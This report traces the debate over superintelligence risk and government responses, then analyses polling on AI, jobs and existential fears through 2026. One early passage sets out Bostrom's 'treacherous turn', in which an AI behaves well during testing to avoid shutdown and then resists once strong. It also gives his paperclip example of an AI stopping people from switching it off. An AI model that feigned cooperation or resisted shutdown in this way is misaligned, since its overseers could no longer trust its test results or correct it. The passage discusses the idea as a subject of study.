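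The debate reached Congress through nanotechnology. In April 2003, Kurzweil testified at *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), a House Committee on Science hearing on a bill to fund research in the field. Congress passed a nanotechnology law that year, almost twenty years before ChatGPT. It requires the federal research programme to ensure that people consider societal concerns, including the possible use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The law obliges officials only to think about this possibility and sets no limit on what anyone may build.

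### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, turned these scattered warnings into a systematic argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He said that a machine could be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal, including a pointless one. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?* (Chen, 2014) describes Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligence that only wants more paper clips. Even if it hated no one, it would have reason to take raw materials to make more paper clips, and to stop people from switching it off, because then it could make none. Bostrom argued that the same holds for nearly every goal. In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, he compares people facing such a machine to gorillas, whose survival now depends on a more intelligent species, humans.

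In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his book, Bostrom explains why testing an AI system before release might fail to reveal that it is dangerous. A weak system with the wrong goal does best by cooperating, because its makers would otherwise shut it down or change it. As it gets cleverer, it gets better at pleasing them, so its test results improve. Once it is strong enough to resist, it no longer has a reason to cooperate. Bostrom called this the "treacherous turn". He also predicted that people would ignore warnings about it because earlier alarms would have proved false, smarter machines would have had fewer accidents, and large industries would have money at stake.

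Many AI researchers were unconvinced. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese company Baidu, compared the fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that humans want to dominate because natural selection made them that way, and that a machine need not share that drive. Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, saw no reason anyone would build a machine with an instinct for self-preservation. In Bostrom's argument, a machine without that instinct could still protect itself as a means to its goal. The argument depends on the machine pursuing a goal single-mindedly and planning far ahead, and in 2014 no such general-purpose system existed to study.

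### Hawking, Musk and the first open letter

Famous people brought the idea to the public. In May 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three other scientists wrote in a British newspaper that success in creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history", and possibly the last. That December Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book in August 2014 and said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he compared developing it to "summoning the demon". Bill Gates also recommended the book. In *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Brundage complained that Bostrom and his admirers were being widely misrepresented.

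The Future of Life Institute, a new American charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published its first open letter on AI in January 2015. Hawking, Musk, Bostrom and many leading AI researchers signed it. The letter was far milder than the interviews, and this probably helped to attract researchers who thought the talk of demons was silly. It described the possible benefits of AI as huge and called for research on making AI systems robust and making sure they do what people want. Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research. Unlike the institute's much more famous letter of 2023, the 2015 letter did not ask governments for a law or developers for a pause.

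### What governments replied

The American government gave the most detailed response in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a National Science and Technology Council report and the first of President Obama's two papers on AI. The report described an intelligence explosion that might leave humans "extinct at worst" and acknowledged that industry leaders had raised such fears. It concluded that these concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

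They gave two main reasons. The first was that general AI, meaning a machine at least as capable as a person at the full range of mental tasks, was at least decades away. Earlier predictions had been too optimistic. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat humans at chess within ten years, but it took forty. The officials thought it very unlikely that machines would broadly match human intelligence in the next 20 years, a forecast that already looked doubtful ten years later.

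The other reason was that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears were justified. These policies were to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and to fund research on future ones. This is sensible if experience with existing systems carries over to much cleverer ones. It would not carry over in Bostrom's treacherous turn, where a system's good behavior while it is weak is misleading. Also, some policies, such as a power to halt the training of a model, make sense only if the fears are justified.

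Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argued in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* that the officials had made weak recommendations on transparency because they expected too little of AI. He wanted democratic control over AI development. Obama himself was relaxed, joking to *Wired* that one just needed "somebody close to the power cord". Wiener had questioned that solution in 1960 because the person might not know when to pull the cord.

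Two British parliamentary committees thought it was too early for general AI regulation. In October 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee judged it "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations" for AI, though it wanted a standing commission to examine the ethical and legal questions. In April 2018 a House of Lords committee reported that popular portrayals of AI were far removed from the "mundane reality". It concluded that "Blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate" and preferred to rely on existing regulators.

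The European Parliament came closer to expressing alarm, in the robotics resolution whose draft had proposed a robot tax. Mady Delvaux warned in that draft, in May 2016, that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades, and that this might threaten humanity's control of its own creation and even "the survival of the species". In the version it adopted in February 2017, the Parliament mentioned only a possibility that AI could do so "in the long-term", and left out the threats to control and survival. The resolution was not binding, since only the European Commission can propose EU laws. The Parliament mainly wanted a law on who should pay when a robot causes damage.

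In its National AI Strategy of September 2021, the British government said it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. "Non-aligned" meant that the system's goals would differ from what people want. Few governments had said anything so direct. Ministers promised to work with researchers and national security officials to understand what the state could do about catastrophic risks. But this was a small part of a ten-year plan to make Britain an AI superpower, and the plan contained no rule on general AI. In July 2022 the government proposed light regulation and said it would ask regulators to concentrate on high-risk concerns "rather than hypothetical or low risks".

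### Why there were statements but no rules

Fear for jobs had by this time produced a national commission and several training programmes in the United States alone. Two papers that Obama's White House wrote within about ten weeks in 2016 help explain why the two fears were treated differently. The White House saw little reason to change policy because of superintelligence, but on jobs it wrote that "Aggressive policy action will be needed" to help the people who lost out. Both papers assumed that machines would not broadly match human intelligence for at least 20 years. Superintelligence would therefore not be a problem during that time, although self-driving trucks could still put truck drivers out of work.

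Governments could also count the unemployed, who had votes, while superintelligence had no known victims. It had not arrived by the dates Good had given, and experts disagreed so widely that a minister could find a respected scientist to support almost any position.

It was also unclear what a law should require. Governments could retrain workers through existing schools and unemployment offices. But an official who read Bostrom in 2014 and was convinced by him had no reliable test for a dangerous AI system and no agency to run one. The people who gave the warnings offered little help. Good wanted the machine built soon, Vinge thought laws were useless, and the signatories of the 2015 letter asked for research. Musk did urge American state governors in July 2017 to regulate AI before it was too late. Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, replied that he was surprised to hear a call for regulation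 before anyone knew exactly what they were dealing with.

Competition also mattered, but in a less simple way than Vinge supposed. A government that wants a strong AI industry can retrain workers without slowing the industry down, and may even help it by supplying skilled staff. Limiting how capable AI systems may become would work directly against that aim. Funding safety research, as the American officials recommended in 2016, was the nearest equivalent to retraining.

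## How has public worry about AI and jobs changed since ChatGPT?

American workers are nearly twice as likely to fear losing their own jobs to technology as they were before ChatGPT. Broader concern about AI also jumped in 2023 but has hardly changed since. Most people in Europe and the United States expected machines to destroy jobs long before ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT mainly made office workers think they might lose their own jobs too.

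### Fear for one's own job

The polling company Gallup asks American workers whether they worry about various things happening to them in the near future, such as a layoff, a pay cut, or technology making their job obsolete. The share who worried about technology making their job obsolete was 13% in 2017, 17% in 2019, and 15% in 2021. It reached 22% in August 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release, according to Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete*.

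Nearly all of the increase came from college graduates. Axios' *New office lingo* reported that the share of graduates who were worried rose from 8% to 20%, while the share among workers without a degree rose from 22% to 24%. If about half of the workers were graduates, which would fit the overall figures, graduates account for six of the seven points. Graduates had felt fairly safe because people mostly associated automation with warehouses and assembly lines. ChatGPT could write reports and computer code, which many graduates do for a living. Lydia Saad, who directs Gallup's social research in the United States, told Axios that ChatGPT's introduction "seems like the obvious catalyst".

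The rest of Gallup's list supports her. Workers' worries about layoffs, pay cuts and shorter hours did not grow significantly between 2021 and 2023, and they should have if workers had simply become nervous about the economy. Gallup asked about technology in general, so some workers may have had robots in mind, but that would not explain why the fear spread among graduates in particular.

Younger and lower-paid workers also became more worried. The share of workers aged 18 to 34 who were worried rose from 17% to almost 30%, according to HR Dive. In 2023, 27% of workers earning less than $100,000 a year were worried, compared with 17% of those earning more. Together with the figures for graduates, this suggests that the fear spread fastest among people early in an office career, although separate breakdowns by age, pay and education can't confirm it.

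The share of U.S. workers who feared losing their jobs to technology then levelled off for a while, at 22% in 2023 and 20% in 2025. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that it rose seven points in a year to 27% in August 2026. Sputnik's *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a report in Chinese by the Russian state news agency, confirms the 2025 figure and says the 2026 poll covered 1,200 adults. Roughly six in ten American adults have jobs, so about 700 workers would have answered the question. Chance alone can produce a difference of up to about five points between two samples of that size, so the two-point fall probably means nothing, but the seven-point rise is outside that range.

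The 2026 figure is the highest since the series began, according to Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malaysian report of the poll. Graduates and other workers were only four points apart, so the wide gap of 2021 has not returned. Age now divides workers more than education does, with 34% of those under 45 worried, compared with 19% of those aged 45 or over. More workers feared that technology would make their job obsolete than feared a layoff (24%). Some people may take "obsolete" to mean that their skills will gradually lose value, which would explain the difference even though an obsolete job usually ends in a layoff. A count of dismissals would miss that harm, as it would have missed much of what happened to the handloom weavers.

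Other polls produce much higher figures because their questions are easier to agree with. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) found that about half of internet users in the United States and China agreed that AI might replace their jobs. People can agree with that without worrying about it or expecting it to happen soon. In an opt-in poll from May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat worried that AI would replace "jobs they rely on". That phrase could include a parent's job, or a nurse's or bus driver's. These questions differ from Gallup's, so neither figure can be used to extend its series.

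### Other people's jobs

Far more people expect machines to take jobs in general than fear for their own, and this was already true before ChatGPT. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 72% of Americans said they worried about a future in which robots and computers could do many human jobs. Only 30% thought machines were at least somewhat likely to do their own job within their lifetime.

Europeans gave similar answers. In Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, 70% of people agreed in 2012 that robots "steal people's jobs", and 72% agreed in 2017, when the question also mentioned AI. Most people in these surveys nevertheless had a favourable view of robots, so many Europeans evidently thought robots were worth having even if they took jobs. Pew later published results from ten countries, and large majorities in all of them expected automation to cause significant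 job losses (Taipei Times, 2018). The lowest share was 65%, in the United States.

Pew has comparable survey results on AI and jobs only from 2024 onward. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share of American adults who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026, when only 5% expected more jobs. The wording differs too much from earlier surveys to show how opinion changed around the release of ChatGPT, but most Americans were already worried before then.

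The gap between general and personal fear also appears within a single survey. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 52% of American workers were worried about the future use of AI in the workplace, but only 32% thought it would mean fewer opportunities for themselves in the long run. Some workers reported more than one feeling about AI at work, with 36% saying they felt hopeful and 33% overwhelmed.

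People can reasonably expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and still think their own is safe, though wishful thinking may explain part of the gap. If AI eliminates one job in five over the next 20 years, everyone who expects fewer jobs will be right, and so could the four workers in five who think their own job is safe. The surveys also cover different periods, with Gallup asking about the near future and Pew about two decades, so a 60-year-old worker could expect mass unemployment and still feel secure until retirement.

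### Concern about AI in general

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. The question does not mention jobs, but job loss was already one of the main reasons people gave for their concern that year. The table compares the answers with Gallup's series and with answers to Pew's question about fewer jobs. The Pew figures come from McClain and Park.

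| Year | Workers who fear technology will make their job obsolete | Adults more concerned than excited about AI | Adults who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 13% | | |
| 2019 | 17% | | |
| 2021 | 15% | 37% | |
| 2022 | | 38% | |
| 2023 | 22% | 52% | |
| 2024 | | 51% | 64% |
| 2025 | 20% | 50% | |
| 2026 | 27% | 52% | 71% |

Almost all of the increase in concern came between Pew's survey in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and its survey around the start of August 2023. Concern therefore grew over the months after the release rather than immediately. During those months, millions of people tried the chatbot, OpenAI released a more capable model, GPT-4, and well-known researchers warned of human extinction. The surveys cannot separate the effects of these events.

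In the United States, concern rose in the first half of 2023 and then stayed at about the same level for three years. This timing matters to the question of whether fear produced laws, because a politician who proposed an AI law in 2025 faced a public that was worried but, by this measure, had not recently become more worried.

However, the measure doesn't capture how strongly people feel, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. Other questions suggest that attitudes hardened in 2026. Park (2026), in *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026*, reports that a larger share of the 5,273 adults Pew surveyed that October thought AI was moving too fast than in earlier surveys. Expectations of harm to the environment and to schools also rose sharply, and young adults drove both increases. Some of the recent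 growth in hostility to AI therefore has little to do with employment.

In a poll that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published in October 2026, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to protect the country's workforce, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. Only about half said so of promoting innovation.

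One interviewee, Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, worried mainly that self-driving trucks would take jobs, including his own. He also brought up *The Terminator*, a film in which machines try to exterminate humanity. The same person may well fear both unemployment and killer machines, though pollsters ask about them separately.

Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five of the American surveys that Roser compared, which is stronger evidence than any single poll. The share giving the positive answer was 9% in surveys by Pew and Gallup, which both offered a middle answer, and 34% when Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good. Strong enthusiasm was especially rare. In an October survey by the polling company Ipsos, 2% called AI "extremely good" for society, while 17% called it "extremely bad".

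Roser also points out that concerned Americans outnumbered excited ones by about two to one in Pew's 2021 survey and by more than five to one in 2026. Falling excitement contributed more to this change than rising concern did. The share of people who were mainly excited fell by half, from 18% to 9%, while the share who were mainly concerned grew by about two fifths, from 37% to 52%. Pew's 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition, so comparisons with that year are slightly less reliable.

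### The young and the old

Pew's national figure has been flat since 2023, but concern has risen among younger Americans and fallen among those aged 50 to 64. The share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%, leaving them less concerned than the under-30s. Americans aged 65 and over hardly changed and remained the most concerned, at 59%.

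The share of young adults who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs also rose, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, about the same as among people aged 30 to 64. A change that takes 20 years will affect young adults far more than 60-year-olds, which may be why they are worried now. But this was equally true in 2023, when they were less worried than older adults, so something else must have changed. They may have had trouble finding a first job, or come to believe that AI had improved enough to do the work they were training for.

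Lack of familiarity is a poor explanation for this worry. McClain and Park note that most adults under 30 use chatbots, and that they are as likely to say these tools hurt their creativity as help it. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that they are also the age group most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for them personally.

### Democrats and Republicans

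In 2021, before ChatGPT, and again in 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By 2025 the parties were nearly level, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats mainly concerned. In June 2026 Democrats were more concerned than Republicans, by 56% to 49%.

Democratic concern has risen at every reading since 2021, from 31% that year to 46% in 2023 and higher since (Pew Research Center, 2025). Republican concern fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, which implies it was 59% in 2023.

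Partisanship may explain why Republicans and Democrats changed places, but it does not explain why the country as a whole became more worried. People often worry less about a policy when their own side is in charge of it, and President Trump, who opposes slowing AI down for fear of helping China, returned to office in January 2025. That would fit the fall in worry among Republicans and the recent rise among Democrats. The AP-NORC poll offers some support, since 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. But the largest increase among Democrats, 15 points, came between 2021 and 2023, when Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president.

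Democrats are also more worried than Republicans about jobs. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans found that 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans were concerned about AI's threat to jobs (da Costa, *61% of Democrats Fear AI Job Loss, Compared To 47% of Republicans*). The gap was wider in the AP-NORC poll, where about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast.

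These gaps are still small by the standards of American politics, and most people in both parties wanted the government to protect workers. They disagreed more about other priorities, with Republicans putting more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats on the environment. A politician from either party could therefore promise to protect jobs from AI without offending their own voters, but a Republican who proposed slowing AI down to do so would find less support.

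### Why are rich countries gloomier?

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI, and so are people in several other rich countries. In a Pew survey of 37 countries published in September 2026, concern was especially widespread in high-income countries (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). People there were also more likely to expect job losses than people in middle-income countries (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*). The United States was the third most pessimistic of the 37 about jobs (TechSpot, 2026, *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market*), but it had been the least pessimistic of the ten countries in Pew's 2018 report. This is weak evidence of a change because the other countries and the questions were different.

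Gallup and Microsoft published a survey the same month, also of 37 countries, with much more positive results. More adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones in every country except the United States, Egypt and the Palestinian territories (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In 25 countries, most of those who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. The two surveys are compatible, because people can enjoy using AI and expect it to make their lives easier while also believing that it will reduce the number of jobs.

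Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, explains that frequent users of AI tend to trust it more and worry about it less. Yet wealthy countries with many daily users tend to be more fearful, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". The Netherlands, Canada, Britain, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta all rank near the top for worry.

Daily AI users can be less worried than other people in every country, even if countries with more users are more worried overall. In a made-up example, 60% of people in a rich country use AI every day. Of these users, 40% are worried, as are 70% of everyone else, so the national figure is 52%. In a poorer country, only 20% use AI every day, and 10% of the users and 30% of the others are worried, which gives 26%. Both users and non-users are more worried in the rich country, so something besides use must be raising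 worry there.

Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that experience with AI may reassure people, or that people who already trust it may be more willing to use it. Trends in the United States don't show which explanation is right. Gallup's polling in February 2026 found that more employees were using AI frequently and that more were alarmed about new technology replacing their jobs (Sanders, 2026), but the alarmed employees may not have been the ones using it. Many of those who did not use AI said they preferred to work without it or objected to it on ethical grounds.

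The kind of work people do is a more promising explanation. Rich countries have more office jobs, and current AI systems are better at office work than at farming or building. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies but only 26% in low-income countries. This matches the increase among American graduates in 2023, and it would explain why fear for jobs is greater in rich countries even if people everywhere had the same opinion of the technology. It fits India badly, because about two thirds of internet users there thought AI might replace their jobs, more than in the United States, according to S&P Global. But Indian internet users are not typical of the whole population, and many may work in the kind of office job that AI can do.

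Diego-Rosell suggested another possibility, that people who are already anxious or stressed carry those feelings over to AI. That is plausible for the Palestinian territories, where people are living through a war. He acknowledged that the survey cannot show how much of the worry is about AI. The idea is also hard to test, because in almost any country where people worry about AI, they also have other things to be anxious about.

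Wealth alone doesn't explain why some countries are more worried than others either. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* reports that in 2025 a median of 34% of adults across 25 countries were more concerned than excited about AI. The share was about half in the United States, Italy and Australia, but also in Brazil, which is much poorer. In South Korea, a rich country with an advanced technology industry, it was only 16%. Two thirds of South Korean internet users told S&P Global's pollsters that AI might replace their jobs, so the low level of concern doesn't simply reflect confidence about work. South Koreans seem to see the same threat as Americans do but mind it less. South Korea's working-age population is shrinking, which could make labour-saving machines more welcome, but Italy's is shrinking too, and Italians are among the most concerned.

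## Do people fear that AI will outsmart and endanger humans?

Most Americans say they are worried that AI could threaten human survival, but few rank this among their main concerns, and more fear people misusing AI than AI acting on its own. In 2015, years before ChatGPT, 44% of Americans were already worried that intelligent machines might threaten the human race. The share was higher in early 2023, and higher again in 2026 on similar questions. Pollsters have repeated few of these questions, so it is hard to say exactly when the fear grew. Most of the surveys are American.

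### Before ChatGPT

Newspapers provide the longest record. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 and found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots. Three paid online workers read each paragraph and marked any hopes or fears it expressed. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. Even so, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one throughout.

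The tripling is based on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and Fast and Horvitz counted a mention even if only one of three workers saw it. When they checked this rule on another theme, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs were selected wrongly. That probably doesn't explain the trend, because the workers would have made similar mistakes with old and new articles. Fast and Horvitz also found a rise in comments on Reddit between 2010 and 2015. But quotes from Stephen Hawking's warnings in a newspaper are not evidence that its readers share his fears.

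The most useful poll of readers' own views is Monmouth University (2023), because it asked the same questions in April 2015 and January 2023. In 2015, 16% of the 1,005 Americans polled were very worried that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race", 28% were somewhat worried and 55% were not worried. Few respondents could have thought about it much, since 30% had never heard the term "artificial intelligence". The 2015 poll also came four months after Hawking's warning on the BBC, so fear may have been unusually high.

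Three years later, Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared this fear with other worries about AI. In June 2018 they surveyed 2,000 Americans from a YouGov panel. Each person estimated how likely five problems, drawn at random from a list of 13, were to affect large numbers of people within ten years. People rated privacy violations and AI-assisted cyberattacks among the most likely. They rated technological unemployment about 7 percentage points lower. A failure of a critical AI system that killed at least a tenth of humanity was among the least likely, another 5 points lower.

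People also thought it less important to manage that catastrophe than to manage AI systems that might unintentionally harm their users. Zhang and Dafoe attribute this to people taking likelihood into account when they judged importance. If so, people who rank extinction low in such a survey may still think it would be terrible.

The same survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. This is a lower bar than superintelligence. *High-level machine intelligence*, a fuller report of the results from Zhang and Dafoe's research centre, GovAI, shows that 34% of Americans expected such machines to harm humanity on balance, including 12% who expected an extremely bad outcome, possibly extinction. The typical respondent saw a 54% chance that the machines would exist by 2028, much sooner than most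 AI researchers expected.

The 12% in 2018 and the 44% in 2015 are compatible because Zhang and Dafoe asked people which outcome they expected, while Monmouth asked whether they were worried. People often worry about things they don't expect, such as a house fire. Other polls from before ChatGPT also found plenty of unease. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022) lists one in which 52% thought AI would become smarter than humans and 51% thought humans would be unable to control it.

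### What changed with ChatGPT

When Monmouth repeated its question in late January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, 55% of Americans were worried that AI could endanger the human race, up 11 points from 2015. The share who were very worried rose from 16% to 25%. Chance could produce a difference of about seven or eight points between two samples like these, so the 11-point increase is probably real.

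The same share in both years, just over 70%, said that machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy. Just over 40% in both years expected AI to do more harm than good. So fear for the human race grew without a general turn against AI.

ChatGPT may not have caused this. The two polls were nearly eight years apart, and in that time Bostrom's and Musk's warnings reached a wide audience. By January 2023, 60% of Americans had heard of products like ChatGPT, but people who had followed AI news closely were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing. If ChatGPT had frightened people, those who had heard most about it should have been more worried.

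Surveys taken closer together give better evidence of when views changed, though these asked about other things. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 500 elected county, town and city officials in spring 2022 and a similar number a year later. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%.

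These are large changes for one year, and they matter more for policy than a similar change among voters would, because these people hold office. However, they do not write national laws, and they were not necessarily thinking of superintelligence. Far more of them expected increased surveillance (83%) than fewer jobs (48%), and they most favoured stricter data privacy rules and retraining. Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that other events in those months may have influenced the answers.

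The change also appeared in Switzerland. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) gave the same questionnaire to about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and about 1,500 in summer 2023. For each of seven kinds of decision, respondents said whether it was acceptable to use AI and how much control people should keep, from humans deciding alone to AI deciding alone. The share of answers that called AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23% to 30%, and the share that wanted humans to decide alone rose from 18% to 26%. Wanting humans to stay in charge is not the same as fearing that AI will outsmart them, because people may simply think AI makes mistakes.

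The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, has asked people whether they support a ban on developing AI systems that can feel. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that support rose slightly, from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023, though some supporters may have wanted to protect the machines rather than themselves. When the institute surveyed two samples at the same time in late 2024, 66% of the more representative sample supported a ban, compared with 57% of people recruited through Prolific, who also saw AI as less of a threat. A researcher who switched between these two sample suppliers from one survey to the next could have mistaken this gap for a change in public opinion.

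*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) cites a study of newspaper headlines that found more coverage of AI, and a more negative tone, after ChatGPT's release. It is hard to tell whether the headlines worried readers or reflected a worry they already had.

### The polls of September 2026

Several pollsters asked Americans about AI's danger to humanity in September 2026, when the subject was prominent in the news after the incident at OpenAI and public warnings from people inside the AI industry.

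In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 38% of adults were very concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", 35% were somewhat concerned, and 25% were not concerned. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, in which about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Of those polled, 17% were almost certain it could, and 22% saw little or no risk. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models "will act on their own to harm people".

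The figure was only 27% in the poll for *The Argument* discussed earlier, which asked whether AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Much of this difference comes from the wording. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe has good reason to be concerned and might call the chance moderate, but would not call the catastrophe likely. The word "terrified" in the title of Landymore's article is too strong for many of these people.

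Monmouth's question from January 2023 is the closest match to Quinnipiac's, since both asked about humanity's survival and offered two worried answers and two unworried ones. The worried share rose from 55% in Monmouth's poll to 73% in Quinnipiac's, and the very worried share rose from 25% to 38%. The wording was not identical, but that alone probably doesn't explain an 18-point increase.

Some of that increase, however, almost certainly came before 2026. In July 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI, found that 76% of voters were at least somewhat concerned about a threat to the existence of the human race. The poll probably exaggerated the fear, because three of its four answers expressed concern. Even so, its figure is higher than the 73% Quinnipiac found three years later, which makes it hard to present that level of concern as new.

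There is some evidence of a more recent increase in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which is based on a poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September. But Quinnipiac found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had hardly changed since March. The summer's events may have made people more worried about extreme dangers without changing their views of AI in everyday life, much as Monmouth found between 2015 and 2023.

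It is clearer that the parties have switched positions on this fear since 2023, as they have on concern about AI in general. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, 61% of Americans agreed that AI could threaten humanity's future, including 70% of Donald Trump's voters and 60% of Joe Biden's, according to The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity's future*. In the 2026 Politico poll, 60% of Trump's voters and 70% of Kamala Harris's saw at least a moderate risk.

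People can worry about human survival without thinking that AI will escape human control. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Many of the 73% may have been thinking of a terrorist who uses AI to make a weapon, or of a government at war. A law against misuse could satisfy them without addressing loss of control. Still, a third of the public is a large group for a danger that had seemed like science fiction to most politicians ten years earlier.

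### Slow down, pause or stop?

Support for holding AI back ranges from about a quarter to nearly three quarters of respondents, depending on the answer options they are given. The 2023 figures in this table come from AI Impacts. Public First is a polling company, and Rethink Priorities is a research organisation.

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, March 2023 | Ban new research into AI? | 24% good idea, 48% bad idea |
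| Public First, March 2023 | Speed up, slow down or keep the same pace? | 33% slow down, 39% same pace, 11% speed up |
| YouGov, early April 2023 | Six-month pause on some AI development, after a message in favour | 69% support |
| YouGov, a week later | Six-month pause, in a follow-up with some modified questions | 58% support |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Pause on AI research, after arguments for and against | 51% support |
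| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | Slow down or go faster? | 72% slow down, 12% go faster |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% support |
| Politico, September 2026 | Is AI now so advanced that development should pause? | 48% agree |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Choice of four policies on pace | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

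Support for a pause depends partly on the arguments people read first. It was 69% after a message in favour and 51% after arguments from both sides, though other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Answers also depend on whether people are offered a middle option. In March 2023, when people could choose to keep the same pace, only a third wanted to slow down. Four months later, the AI Policy Institute offered no such option, and 72% wanted to slow down.

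Support also falls as the proposed measure becomes more severe. Agreeing to "slow down" commits people to very little, and they can imagine it happening without losing anything. A legally enforced pause requires a government to stop companies from doing something, and a ban on research has no obvious end. A campaigner who cites support for slowing down as support for a ban is therefore misusing the polls.

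The September 2026 results are consistent when the answer choices are taken into account. Quinnipiac's "stop" was close to what other pollsters call a pause, because it would last only until somebody could evaluate the systems' safety. It was chosen by 30%, compared with 48% for Politico's pause, probably because many people who might have accepted a pause could choose to slow down instead. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

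In total, 77% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted AI companies to slow down or pause. In March 2023, half of the people in Public First's poll preferred the same pace or a faster one. The two polls offered different choices, but support for slowing down seems to have grown considerably since ChatGPT's first months.

People were most united on safety standards. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Because the question mentioned a drawback, this result is better evidence of support for regulation than most others in these polls. But most of these people wanted slower development anyway. A question that mentioned higher prices or falling behind China would have been a harder test of their support.

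### How firm is the fear?

Gallup found that very few Americans name AI unprompted as the country's biggest problem. Even when asked about AI, most people do not volunteer fear. In May 2023, Fox News asked registered voters for their reaction to AI in their own words, and 16% gave an answer that Fox News classed as afraid, scared or dangerous, according to AI Impacts. That was the most common kind of reaction, but it could include fear of fraud or unemployment.

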